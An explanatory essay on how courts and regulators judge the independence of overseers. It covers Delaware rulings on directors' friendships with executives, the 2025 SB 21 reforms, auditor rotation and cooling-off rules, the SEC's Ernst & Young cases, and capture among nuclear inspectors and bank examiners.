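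In deals with a controlling owner, the court also looks at how the committee behaved. A footnote in *Beam v. Stewart*, discussed below, describes an earlier case in which two of a committee's three members took so little part that the third, arguably the least detached, in effect acted as the whole committee. The court in that case gave the company no credit for forming the committee.

One dispute can involve all three situations. After the software company Oracle bought NetSuite in 2016, shareholders alleged that Larry Ellison, a co-founder and large shareholder of both companies, had forced Oracle to overpay. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, a special litigation committee investigated, tried to settle and eventually handed the case back to the shareholders. After a ten-day trial, the Court of Chancery found that a separate special committee had negotiated the purchase free of Ellison's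 influence. The directors had earlier taken the unusual step of waiving their right to control the claims, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling That Oracle Founder's Undisclosed Post-Merger Plans Didn't* (2025).

### A shared social circle

The leading case on ordinary friendship concerned Martha Stewart, whose company sold magazines, television programmes and household goods under her name. A shareholder, Monica Beam, alleged that Stewart had harmed the company by illegally selling shares in another business, ImClone, and by mishandling the publicity that followed. Beam sued without first asking the board to act.

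The board had six members. Stewart plainly could not decide whether to sue herself, and nobody disputed on appeal that the company's president, who worked under her, could not either. Beam therefore needed to cast reasonable doubt on only one more director, because an evenly divided board is enough to excuse demand. Her complaint concentrated on three:

- Arthur Martinez had run Sears, which sold many of the company's products. The president had told a magazine that he was an old friend of hers and Stewart's.
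- Darla Moore had attended a wedding reception where Stewart was also a guest. A *Fortune* article had described their close friendship, and Moore had taken the board seat of another of Stewart's friends.
- Naomi Seligman also sat on the board of a publisher that was planning an unflattering biography of Stewart. She had contacted its chief executive, allegedly at Stewart's request, to express concern.

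Chief Justice Veasey (2004), in *Beam v. Stewart*, held for a unanimous court that none of this was enough to cast reasonable doubt on the directors' independence. Directors often move in the same social and business circles, and a rule against such contact would disqualify directors on most boards. Seligman's call might have served the company, because its business depended on Stewart's reputation. The lower court had considered Moore "quite a close call", but the Supreme Court did not think the question was close. Stewart's 94% of the votes did not help Beam either, because the power to choose directors does not by itself show that they will do as the owner wishes.

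Veasey accepted that some friendships are at least as close as family ties and can disqualify a director. The shareholder must give facts suggesting that the director would rather risk their reputation than the relationship. Veasey doubted that many directors would, because outside directors have usually built their careers elsewhere and have reputations to protect.

This test accounts for a director's reluctance to object to a friend's conduct, but not for the way friendship can lead the director to read the evidence more kindly. A director who sincerely believes that a friend did nothing wrong sees no risk to their own reputation, so concern for it offers little protection against this bias. Moore and colleagues' experiments, in which people underestimated their own bias, suggest that this gap is serious.

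Veasey also thought Beam could have done more research. Delaware allows shareholders with a proper purpose to inspect company records before they sue. Those records might have revealed cronyism in how the company chose its directors, which might have changed the result.

### Two professors and their university

Nine months before *Beam*, the Court of Chancery had reached the opposite result in a case involving weaker social ties. Four Oracle directors, including Ellison, sold shares in January 2001 at $30 or more. Ellison's sales alone raised more than $894 million, though they were only 2% of his holding. On 1 March the company announced it had missed its forecasts, and the price fell to $16.88. Shareholders alleged insider trading.

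Oracle formed a special litigation committee of two directors who had joined the board after these events. Joseph Grundfest was a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, and Hector Garcia-Molina chaired Stanford's computer science department. They and their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should not sue.

The report revealed few connections between the accused directors and Stanford. The shareholders found many more when they questioned witnesses and obtained documents:

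- Michael Boskin, one of the accused, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest in the 1970s. Both men were senior fellows of the same Stanford economic policy institute and sat on its steering committee.
- Donald Lucas, another of the accused, had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million. He also chaired the institute's advisory board, and its conference centre carried his name.
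- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford. He had also discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme there at around the time the two professors joined Oracle's board.

Vice Chancellor Strine (2003) accepted in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* that none of this threatened the professors' livelihoods, since both had tenure and neither had to raise money for the university. The committee argued that a director lacks independence only if the accused person dominates and controls him. In response, Strine gave the example of two wealthy brothers on one board. Neither needs the other's money or takes his orders, but no sensible person would let one investigate the other. People also act out of love, friendship and collegiality, and Strine saw no reason to assume that directors have "unusual social bravery".

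The judge doubted Grundfest's independence because Grundfest could hardly assess the conduct of Boskin, his old teacher, without thinking about their connections. The judge did not find that Grundfest had been lenient, and someone in Grundfest's position might even have been harder on Boskin to avoid any suspicion of favouritism. Grundfest was half the committee and its more active member, so doubt about him was enough to defeat the committee's request to end the suit.

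The committee also claimed that its members had not known how much the accused directors had given. This weakened its case, because it had to prove its own independence and had apparently not looked into obvious facts. Grundfest had received part of a $50,000 gift for his research after giving a speech at Lucas's request, and he worked with an institute whose conference centre was named after Lucas.

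Strine admitted that he was drawing on "a general sense of human nature", as neither side had cited research on how people behave in institutions. He also disclosed in a footnote that he had spoken at Stanford's Directors' College, which Grundfest ran. A judge who specializes in company law is likely to know professors who specialize in it, so judges may have the same kinds of personal ties that they are assessing in directors.

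The ruling did not establish that anyone had traded illegally, and in 2004 Strine granted judgment to Ellison and Oracle's finance chief on the insider-trading claims.

In *Beam*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether special litigation committees face a stricter definition of independence, but observed that the opposite burdens of proof and the shareholders' differing access to evidence might be enough to explain the different results. A special litigation committee must prove that it is "above reproach", while an ordinary board is presumed independent. Beam might have had a better case if she had been able to question Moore under oath about Moore's friendship with Stewart. With only press reports, the Oracle shareholders would have known about some of Ellison's plans but probably not about Grundfest's research money.

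The burden does not explain every inconsistency. Strine acknowledged that Delaware courts had applied their principles unevenly. They had ruled that a brother-in-law and a grandson could not decide impartially whether to sue their relatives, but that a cousin could. They had also ruled that one university president was not independent of an executive who had given his university $25 million, but that another was independent of an executive who had given more than $1 million.

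### Fifty years of friendship

Later plaintiffs succeeded at the stage where Beam had failed. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), shareholders of a public energy company challenged its $78 million deal with a private business. The family of the energy company's chairman, A. R. Sanchez Jr., owned the private business and was also the energy company's largest shareholder, with about 16%.

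The outcome depended on a director named Alan Jackson. *Delaware Court Refinement of Director Independence Analysis* (Deckelbaum, Hamill and colleagues, 2015) explains that Jackson and Sanchez had been close friends for 50 years and had significant business ties. Jackson worked mainly as an executive at a company over which Sanchez had substantial influence. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court and allowed the claim to continue.

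The lower court had examined the friendship and the business ties separately and found neither sufficient. The Supreme Court considered them together because a friendship can matter more when the friend also has influence over the director's job, and vice versa. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the ruling, *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez*, the "deep friendship" and Jackson's job together supported an inference that he could not act independently of Sanchez.

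*Sanchez* is less useful as a guide to friendship alone because the director's job was also connected to his friend. A court might still consider a director independent if the friendship were equally long but the director's career were unrelated to it, though any court would find 50 years of closeness hard to dismiss.

### The co-owned aeroplane

The aeroplane case that Cleary Gottlieb describes involved Zynga, an online games company. Its founder Mark Pincus and other insiders sold 20.3 million shares at $12 each shortly before an earnings announcement, under an exemption from the company's usual trading restrictions. The share price later fell by almost three-quarters. A shareholder alleged that the sellers had used confidential information and that other directors had been disloyal in approving the sale.

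Zynga had nine directors, so the shareholder had to cast doubt on five. Three were already in doubt, because Pincus and Reid Hoffman had sold shares and the new chief executive answered to Pincus as controlling shareholder. The shareholder therefore needed only two of the other six.

One was Ellen Siminoff, who with her husband co-owned a small private aeroplane with Pincus. Strine (2016), by then chief justice, reasoned in *Sandys v. Pincus* that families rarely share an aeroplane, because it is expensive and they must keep agreeing on its use. He inferred that the friendship was close enough to influence anyone's judgement, as a family tie would. The shareholder did not have to provide a diary of the friends' meetings.

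The other two directors, William Gordon and John Doerr, were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that owned 9.2% of Zynga and had invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded. The firm and Hoffman had also both invested in another start-up. Investors who want access to a founder's next company have a reason to stay on good terms with him, even if nobody has done anything improper. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence* (2017), Strine also emphasized that Zynga itself did not consider the two men independent under Nasdaq's rules, although the company had not explained why and the shareholder had not asked.

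Four of the five justices voted to let the suit proceed, Business Law Today reports. Justice Karen Valihura dissented because she did not think the complaint contained enough specific facts to overcome the presumption of independence. Her view has some merit, since the complaint presented the aeroplane mainly as evidence of a business relationship and the majority supplied the more persuasive interpretation itself. Strine criticized the shareholder for not searching the internet or requesting records about the directors' independence, but Delaware courts must draw reasonable inferences in a shareholder's favour at this stage.

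The judges disagreed about how much a court may infer from one striking fact. The majority only had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt about the directors' independence, so it did not have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as two families sharing an aeroplane because they live near the same airfield and want to split the cost. The law firm Hunton & Williams' *Co-Owning an Airplane and Other Things That May Affect Director Independence* (2017) notes that this was the second time in 14 months that the Supreme Court had reversed a finding that outside directors were independent.

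### A career owed to one family

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the personal tie at issue was a director's gratitude. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the directors had failed to oversee food safety. The lower court accepted that he had cast doubt on the independence of some directors, but he needed one more for the suit to proceed.

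That director, W. J. Rankin, had spent his career at Blue Bell. He started as an assistant to the father of Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and rose to finance chief. The Kruse family had also helped raise money for a local college, which named a building after Rankin. He had retired by the time of the suit and no longer needed the family's support.

The lower court gave weight to Rankin's having once voted against Kruse's wishes on whether the same person should be both chief executive and chair. The Supreme Court gave the vote less weight. As Strine had argued in *Oracle*, disagreeing with someone about how to organize a board is much easier than deciding to sue him. An overseer who has acted independently on ordinary business can still find it painful to accuse a benefactor of serious wrongdoing.

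### What the judges look for

None of these judgments lays down a formula, but the same considerations recur.

Courts give more weight to how close two people are than to whether they call themselves friends. *Sandys* quotes an earlier case that distinguishes between people who occasionally have dinner together and former college roommates whose families have shared a beach house every summer for ten years. Both pairs might call themselves friends, but only the roommates' friendship resembles a family tie.

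A friendship's length is evidence of closeness, because people do not usually maintain an intimate friendship for 50 years unless they value it. Length alone proves less, because colleagues can know each other for decades without becoming close. Delaware courts had refused in earlier decisions to infer bias just from an allegation of a long friendship.

One unusual shared activity can replace a large amount of ordinary evidence that a director and a chief executive are close friends. Few directors own an aeroplane with their chief executive, so joint ownership is stronger evidence of friendship than attending the same wedding, which many have done.

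Gratitude can last longer than any practical dependence. Although Rankin had finished his career and the Stanford professors had secure ones, the court in each case thought a decent person would hesitate to accuse someone who had done so much for them or for an institution they cared about.

The judges weigh all of this together in light of the decision at hand. A director might be able to vote impartially on where to build a factory but not on whether to sue a friend. A shareholder relying on friendship should therefore describe specific events, such as holidays, favours and shared property, because adjectives like "longstanding" did not help Beam.

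### Tesla's directors and Elon Musk

The most famous recent findings about directors' personal ties come from *Tornetta v. Musk*. A Tesla shareholder challenged the pay plan, worth up to about $56 billion, that the board gave Elon Musk in 2018. In January 2024, after a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled for the shareholder and cancelled the plan.

She found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of this decision, although he held only about 22% of its shares. She based this on his voting power, his position as an indispensable founder and chief executive, and his relationships with the people who were supposed to bargain with him. Antonio Gracias, a member of the compensation committee, had done business with Musk for about 20 years and regularly joined his family on holiday. The committee's chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, had known Musk for about 15 years. Tesla's general counsel, who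 worked on the plan, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

McCormick also found that another committee member, Robyn Denholm, had earned most of her wealth from serving on Tesla's board. Before shareholders voted on the plan, Tesla had told them that key directors were independent, which McCormick concluded was misleading. Because the vote was not fully informed, the defendants had to prove that the plan was fair, and they failed.

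The findings in *Tornetta* rest on much fuller evidence than the inferences in *Sandys*, because the directors had testified and the court had seen how the negotiations went. McCormick could compare the directors' ties to Musk with the result of the negotiations, and found little sign of real bargaining. The case is unusually informative about friendship in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the board's generosity came from affection rather than director pay or a sincere belief that Tesla could not do without Musk.

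Tesla's shareholders voted for the plan again in June 2024, but that December McCormick ruled that the vote could not restore it. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed her decision to cancel the plan. The justices considered cancellation unfair because it left Musk unpaid for years of work, and they awarded the shareholder one dollar in nominal damages.

The Supreme Court decided the appeal on the remedy. The justices said they had differing views on whether the defendants were liable and did not settle the question, so they neither endorsed nor overturned McCormick's findings about the directors' ties. The pay plan voided by the 2024 judgment is no longer void, but the 2025 decision did not clear the board.

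### Senate Bill 21

Delaware's legislature had changed the law before that appeal ended. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed in March 2025, gives directors of listed companies a stronger presumption that they are disinterested in a deal. The presumption works in steps:

1. The director must not be a party to the deal.
2. The board must have decided that the director meets the exchange's criteria for independence from the company.
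3. If a controlling owner is involved, the board must apply the same criteria to the director's links with that owner, as though the owner were the company.
4. A court must then presume that the director is disinterested, unless the challenger presents "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who has one.

A material relationship can be familial, financial, professional, employment-related or of some other kind. A director's relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair their objective judgement when negotiating or approving the deal. Friendship is not listed, but a close one can still qualify as an "other" relationship. Nomination or election by an interested person is not sufficient evidence on its own to disqualify a director.

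In the older cases, courts already presumed that directors were independent, but specific facts that raised a reasonable doubt were enough to overcome that presumption. SB 21 requires "substantial" facts, which is presumably a higher standard. The statute does not specify how much higher, so judges will have to decide whether something like a shared aeroplane is substantial enough.

Passing a stock exchange's independence test now helps a director more in court. In *Sandys*, failing Nasdaq's test counted against two directors, but passing it would not have guaranteed that the court considered them independent. Now the board first decides whether its own members pass, and a challenger must overcome that decision.

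Under SB 21, a shareholder with less than half the votes can now count as a controlling owner only if they hold at least a third and have the power to manage the company. The law also makes a controlling owner's deal generally safe from challenge if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it in the required way. Only a deal that takes the company private still needs both approvals.

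Opponents argued that SB 21 was unconstitutional because it took away the Court of Chancery's historic power to do justice in individual cases, and because it applied to some past deals. In early 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both objections in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The ruling did not settle whether the changes were wise.

### The argument over the new presumption

Supporters of SB 21 wanted boards to know in advance whose approval would count. Under the case law, a company could choose a committee carefully and learn years later that a judge considered one member too close to the owner. Lawyers could search for old dinners and donations, and the threat of an expensive trial might force a settlement even when the deal was fair. Supporters also worried that companies would leave Delaware, which depends on registration fees for a large part of its budget. Tesla moved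 its registration to Texas in 2024.

Critics, including many law professors and investors, replied that the legislature had mainly helped controlling owners. The exchange criteria hardly address friendship. In *Oracle*, Strine had already called such definitions "blanket labels" applied without regard to the decision a director has to make. Critics also disliked giving so much weight to a board's judgement of its own members.

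Perhaps the critics' best point is that SB 21 requires stronger facts from shareholders while narrowing their right to inspect company records. Shareholders can normally obtain minutes, board papers and directors' independence questionnaires, but emails are much harder to get. Emails are more likely than minutes to contain evidence of a close friendship, such as plans for a holiday together.

Hwang and Kim's research gives the critics some support. It linked board independence to lower pay for chief executives only where directors were also socially independent, so a presumption based on the conventional measure of independence may protect directors whose ties matter. Supporters can answer that such studies describe averages and rely on crude signs of friendship, so they do not show that judges can reliably identify the friendships that distort decisions. Courts know more about each relationship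 than researchers do, but they never learn how the director would have voted without it.

### How the older cases might come out now

SB 21 does not reopen finished cases, but older disputes give some idea of its reach. *Beam*, *Sanchez*, *Sandys* and *Marchand* all concerned directors' ability to decide about a lawsuit, while the new presumption refers to acts and transactions. A court would first have to decide whether to apply the presumption, or at least its reasoning, to decisions about lawsuits. The table assumes that the court would.

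| Case | Possible result under SB 21 |
|---|---|
| *Beam* | The same, because the shareholder failed even under the easier test |
| *Oracle* | Uncertain. The professors would probably meet the exchange criteria, but a special litigation committee has traditionally had to prove its own independence |
| *Sanchez* | Perhaps the same, because a 50-year friendship combined with the director's job is substantial evidence |
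| *Sandys* | The aeroplane alone might not be enough, but the suit could still proceed |
| *Marchand* | The same, because Blue Bell was not a listed company |
| *Tornetta* | Probably different, because Musk held less than a third of the votes |

*Sandys* could survive because Zynga's board had already decided that the two venture capitalists were not independent, so they would not receive the presumption. Together with the two sellers and the chief executive, they would make five compromised directors out of nine, so the shareholder would not need to show that Siminoff was compromised too.

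The analysis in *Tornetta* would change the most. Musk would no longer count as a controlling owner, and approval by enough disinterested directors could protect the pay plan. A shareholder would have to overcome the presumption with facts about each director. Musk's holidays with Gracias might be enough, but his 15-year acquaintance with Ehrenpreis would be harder to rely on without more detail.

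The presumption of independence would be hardest to overcome where the friends had kept their relationship secret. James Craigie's fellow directors at Church & Dwight had found him independent, so a court would have begun by presuming he was independent in a dispute over a deal in which his friend had an interest. Their holidays together would be strong evidence against that presumption, but a shareholder who used the new inspection rules to obtain Craigie's questionnaires would have found no mention of the holidays.

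## How auditors and resident inspectors are kept at a distance

Outside reviewers do not vote on a company's plans, and their employers can move them to another client or site without ending their careers. Regulators can therefore control reviewers' personal ties in ways that would be hard to apply to a board. They can keep a person off a particular review, limit how many years anyone spends on the same one, and make reviewers wait before taking a job at the company they reviewed.

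Like directors, outside reviewers depend on the company for information and often for their appointment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing audits of AI systems, cites research in which car owners who could pick their inspector picked lenient ones. Reviewers may also go on to work for the managers they deal with during a review.

### Relationships that keep an auditor off the team

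IESBA's detailed rules mainly cover an auditor's links to the client's directors and officers, and to employees with significant influence over the accounts. In the table, "senior jobs" refers to all of these positions.

| Link to the client | What IESBA requires |
|---|---|
| A spouse, partner or dependant has a senior job, or had one during the period under audit | The auditor cannot be on the team |
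| A parent, sibling or independent child has a senior job | The firm must assess the threat, and may remove the auditor or keep them away from the relative's work |
| A close friend has a senior job | The auditor must consult within the firm, which has the same remedies |
| The auditor had a senior job at the client during the period under audit | The auditor cannot be on the team |
| The auditor had a senior job there earlier | The firm must assess the threat, including how long ago the auditor left |

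These rules also cover the personal ties of staff outside the audit team. If an accountant knows that a colleague in the tax department who does no work on the audit is the sister of the client's finance director, the accountant must consult the firm. The firm can then limit the colleague's influence over the audit or ask someone else to review the work.

US rules also bar an auditor's close relatives from accounting and financial oversight jobs at a client, and treat a cohabiting partner like a spouse. They don't list friendship, so it falls under a general standard, under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

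### Auditors who join the client

An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it. If the auditor takes the job, the old team has to question a former colleague who knows how it tests the accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires firms to make team members report job negotiations with a client, and suggests taking them off the audit or having someone review their important judgements.

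Stricter rules apply to key audit partners on audits of public interest entities, which include listed companies. Key audit partners are the lead partner, the partner who reviews the audit's quality and others who make important decisions on it. If one of them takes a senior job at the client, the audit firm loses its independence unless the client has first published audited accounts that cover at least 12 months and that the partner did not help to audit.

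For example, a partner finishes the audit of a company's 2025 accounts in March 2026. If she becomes its finance director that summer, her old firm can no longer act as its independent auditor. She could take the job in spring 2027, once the company has published its 2026 accounts, provided she had no part in auditing them.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set a one-year cooling-off period for most of the audit team, not only partners, but it applies only to a few top financial and executive jobs. European Union law makes a key audit partner wait two years before taking a senior management post at a public interest client. All these periods mainly protect the next audit. They do less to prevent leniency in earlier audits, because an ambitious auditor may be willing to wait a year.

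### Limits on years of service

Rotation rules apply even if an auditor has no known friendship at the client. The main limits for listed companies and other public interest entities are:

| Rules | Who must rotate | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA | Lead partner | Seven years | Five years |
| IESBA | Partner who reviews the audit's quality | Seven years | Three years |
| IESBA | Other key audit partners | Seven years | Two years |
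| United States | Lead and reviewing partners | Five years | Five years |
| United States | Other audit partners | Seven years | Two years |
| European Union | Key audit partners | Seven years | Three years |
| European Union | The audit firm | Ten years, with possible extensions | Four years |

The length of the break between terms matters as much as the limit on each term. Under IESBA's old rules, lead partners took only two years off, so one person could run an audit for 14 of 16 consecutive years. IESBA acknowledged that this looked bad. Changes issued in January 2017 extended the break to five years, according to IESBA's *Stakeholder Questionnaire*. Two full terms and the break between them now take 19 years instead of 16.

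A short break does not restart the seven-year limit, so a lead partner who serves four years and takes three off can return for only three more. During the compulsory break, the partner may not advise the client or the audit team on matters affecting the audit, manage the firm's relationship with the client, or have frequent contact with its senior management. Years spent on the audit before becoming a key partner don't count towards the limit, but the firm must consider them, and it may decide that someone who spent a decade on the audit as a manager should leave earlier.

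The US limits also cover the "relationship" partner, who manages a firm's dealings with the client but may not lead the audit. This partner may serve seven years and must then take two off, according to an SEC staff answer republished by PwC (2003). Very small firms are exempt from rotation if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, reviews the audits concerned at least every three years.

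The EU rules are the only ones in the table that require a company to replace its whole audit firm. Member states may let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

### The Ernst & Young cases

In September 2016, the SEC settled two cases with Ernst & Young (EY). They were the SEC's first enforcement actions over close personal relationships between auditors and clients' staff, according to its *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016). Rotation would not have stopped the friendship in the better documented case.

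In 2010 a New York company told EY that it might change auditors. EY kept the account by offering a new team under a partner, Gregory Bednar. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP and Gregory S. Bednar* (2016) reports that a senior colleague told him it was a "troubled account" and that he understood he was to mend the relationship.

Between 2012 and 2014, Bednar and the client's finance chief took at least seven social trips out of town, often with their families, and stayed at each other's homes. They exchanged hundreds of personal messages. Bednar spent about $109,000 on meals, sports tickets, travel and lodging in connection with the audits for those three years, and EY billed much of it to the client as audit expenses.

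Other people at EY saw parts of this:

- In October 2012, two senior partners learned that Bednar's expenses were by far the highest in his practice. A spreadsheet put them at double the next person's. One of the partners spoke to him about spending less, but neither considered whether he had become too close to a client.
- In September 2014, the client asked EY to explain its expenses. The audit team's reply relabelled "entertainment" as "meals". The client then asked why Bednar had run up $32,000 when he had rarely visited its headquarters in recent months, and nobody answered.
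- In February 2015, Bednar told two senior partners that he had rented three houses for a trip to the Masters golf tournament, partly to celebrate the finance chief's retirement. One of them declined to pay for tickets but thanked him for building lasting client relationships.

A partner on the audit team also knew of at least four overnight trips and had joined one of them.

EY warned in its policies that close friendships could compromise independence, and it forbade partners to take holidays with clients' staff. But when it checked independence, it asked about family, employment and financial links, not specifically about friendships. James Craigie's questionnaire at Church & Dwight had a similar gap. As EY's lead partner, Bednar was also responsible for independence matters on his audit, so it was left to him to report himself, and each year he certified that he was independent.

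He had led the audit for only about 20 months when the period covered by the SEC's findings began, and he left it after less than five years. Replacing the previous team had given him a reason to get close to the client.

The other case involved a romantic relationship between Pamela Hartford, an EY partner on the audit of another public company, and Robert Brehl, that company's chief accounting officer. The SEC found that, because of the relationship, EY's audit work was not independent from March 2012 to June 2014. Hartford's supervisor, Michael Kamienski, knew of facts that suggested a relationship but did not look into them properly or alert EY's independence group.

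EY paid $4.975 million in the first case and $4.366 million in the second. Bednar paid a $45,000 penalty, and Hartford and Brehl paid $25,000 each. The SEC suspended Bednar, Hartford, Kamienski and Brehl from practising before it as accountants. Brehl could apply for reinstatement after one year and the others after three. EY and all four individuals settled without admitting or denying the findings.

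EY's later changes address the problem more directly than rotation could. Its teams now ask both the client's managers and their own members about close relationships, frequent entertainment and shared holidays, so a partner who wants to hide a friendship needs the other person to conceal it too. The firm also has a system for monitoring expenses.

The SEC could act in the Bednar case without showing that anything was wrong with the company's accounts, because the general standard covers independence in appearance. The two settlements are strong evidence that a firm can overlook a close tie, but they don't show whether such ties make audits worse.

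### School ties between auditors and executives

Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) tried to measure that effect in *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* They used Chinese listed companies because individual auditors in China sign the audit report by name, so the researchers could look up where each one had studied. They counted an auditor as connected if he or she had attended the same university as one of the client's executives.

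Connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the client was in financial trouble. Those opinions could be correct if a shared background helps an auditor get better information. But companies with connected auditors also made more use of discretionary accounting adjustments, which can make profits look better, and were more likely to correct their earnings downwards later. Investors reacted less to these companies' profit figures, as though they trusted the figures less. Connected auditors also earned higher fees.

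The results fit leniency better than superior information. They do not show whether the tie caused the leniency, because an executive who wants an easy audit may look for a fellow graduate to do it. Alumni ties may also matter more in Chinese business than elsewhere. Like the studies of directors, this one does not show whether two people were friends.

He, Pittman and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in China for ties between auditors and members of the client's audit committee. This is some evidence against the idea that overseers should know and trust each other, which Zhao's work on ties within committees seemed to support. Trust between two overseers may be less useful when one of them is supposed to check the other.

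### What rotation gains and loses

Like a new director, a new auditor is less attached to old decisions but knows less about the business. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud at US companies was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's appointment, and found no evidence that it became more likely after long service. If audits are weaker in those first years, a ten-year limit on audit firms would give every company weaker audits for three years out of ten. Rotating partners within the same firm loses less knowledge of the business, because most of the team and its records stay.

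Italy made listed companies change audit firms every nine years long before the EU rule. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year. Even so, the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

The best evidence for partner rotation again comes from China. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more common in a departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner seems to have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work. The study does not show that the improvement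 lasts.

*Outsider Oversight* cites a study of US partner rotation that found relatively few benefits overall, but more corrections to published accounts in the first two years after a change of partner. This suggests that new partners find errors their predecessors missed.

The PCAOB considered requiring firm rotation in 2011 and later dropped the idea. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) quotes Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had compared partner rotation with firm rotation, as saying there was little to gain by switching to firm rotation. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported later research that further weakened the case for a US firm-rotation rule. Accounting firms lobbied against such a rule and stood to lose clients from it, but the independent studies also give fairly good reasons to prefer partner rotation. A firm could still have reasons to please an important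 client, and replacing one partner with another doesn't remove them.

### Resident nuclear inspectors

Auditors go back to their own offices between audits, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. These inspectors see the same managers daily and often live nearby for years, so the familiarity threat is much greater than it is for auditors. Being on site also lets them watch ordinary work and notice things that nobody would put in a report.

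Several rules limit inspectors' dependence on the plant. Federal regulations require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site. They may not own shares in the nuclear companies they regulate. Specialists from regional offices carry out other inspections, so the agency gets more than the resident inspectors' view of a plant.

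Under the general ethics rules for federal employees, an inspector must not work on a case involving certain relatives, household members or recent employers if a reasonable person would question the inspector's impartiality, unless an ethics official approves. Friendship is not on the list, but employees should use the same process for any other circumstance that raises the question. Inspectors may accept only small gifts from regulated companies, except for gifts that clearly come from personal friendship. One sign of this is that the friend paid personally. The exception makes sense for birthday presents, but it may also make gifts from an inspector's most generous friend the easiest to justify.

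Inspectors on site can still fail to recognize a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. An NRC review found that agency staff had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not understood their importance, partly because of thin staffing and poor use of experience from other plants. Friendship did not explain the failure, and moving inspectors more often might have made such mistakes more likely.

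Better evidence on repeat visits comes from *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at supplier factories. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. Factories may have fixed problems after the first visit, so the researchers had to control for differences in the factories' records. Better-trained teams reported more violations, which suggests an agency could try training as well as rotation.

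### Bank examiners and the Beim report

Teams of government examiners monitor large US banks all year and may have offices in them. Regulators generally rotate the lead examiner after about five years. Since 2005, federal law has required senior examiners to wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they recently examined.

Studies disagree about whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) mostly found that SEC lawyers heading for private practice were tougher, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. An official's incentive may depend on whether the next employer values favorable treatment or expertise.

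After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's confidential 2009 report, which later became public, described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to disagree with their own superiors. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

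If that account is right, a five-year rotation limit comes far too late. Three weeks is too short to form a close friendship, so the organization's culture was a more likely cause than personal affection, and a newly rotated examiner would have joined the same culture.

The report is useful because Beim had access to the staff, whom outsiders could rarely question. But he relied on interviews held after a disaster, when people naturally look for warnings that someone ignored, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks. His findings are therefore stronger evidence that deference existed at the New York Fed than of what caused it.

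### Cultural capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gets favourable treatment by offering officials something, such as jobs or political support. Cultural capture can happen without such an offer, when overseers adopt the industry's outlook through regular contact and shared status and sincerely come to see its preferred decision as the sensible one.

The law professor James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), where he described three ways it works. Regulators may see themselves as part of the same group as the people they regulate, or look up to those people as richer, more expert or more sophisticated. They may also spend time in the same social networks, where they hear the industry's arguments more often than the public's. Admiration can influence a regulator who has no personal ties to the industry, so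 a rule about friendships would miss some of this influence.

Cultural capture is psychologically plausible, since it resembles Moore and colleagues' finding that people's private beliefs shift towards the side they represent. But it is hard to prove in a real agency, because an examiner who agrees with a bank may have good reasons. Kwak recognizes this difficulty. Before 2008, many economists with no banking clients also believed that markets would restrain banks' risk-taking, so regulators could have learned that view from textbooks.

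A stronger test compares different overseers of the same institution. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) does this using the many US banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule, so differences in their judgements don't come from examining different banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors.

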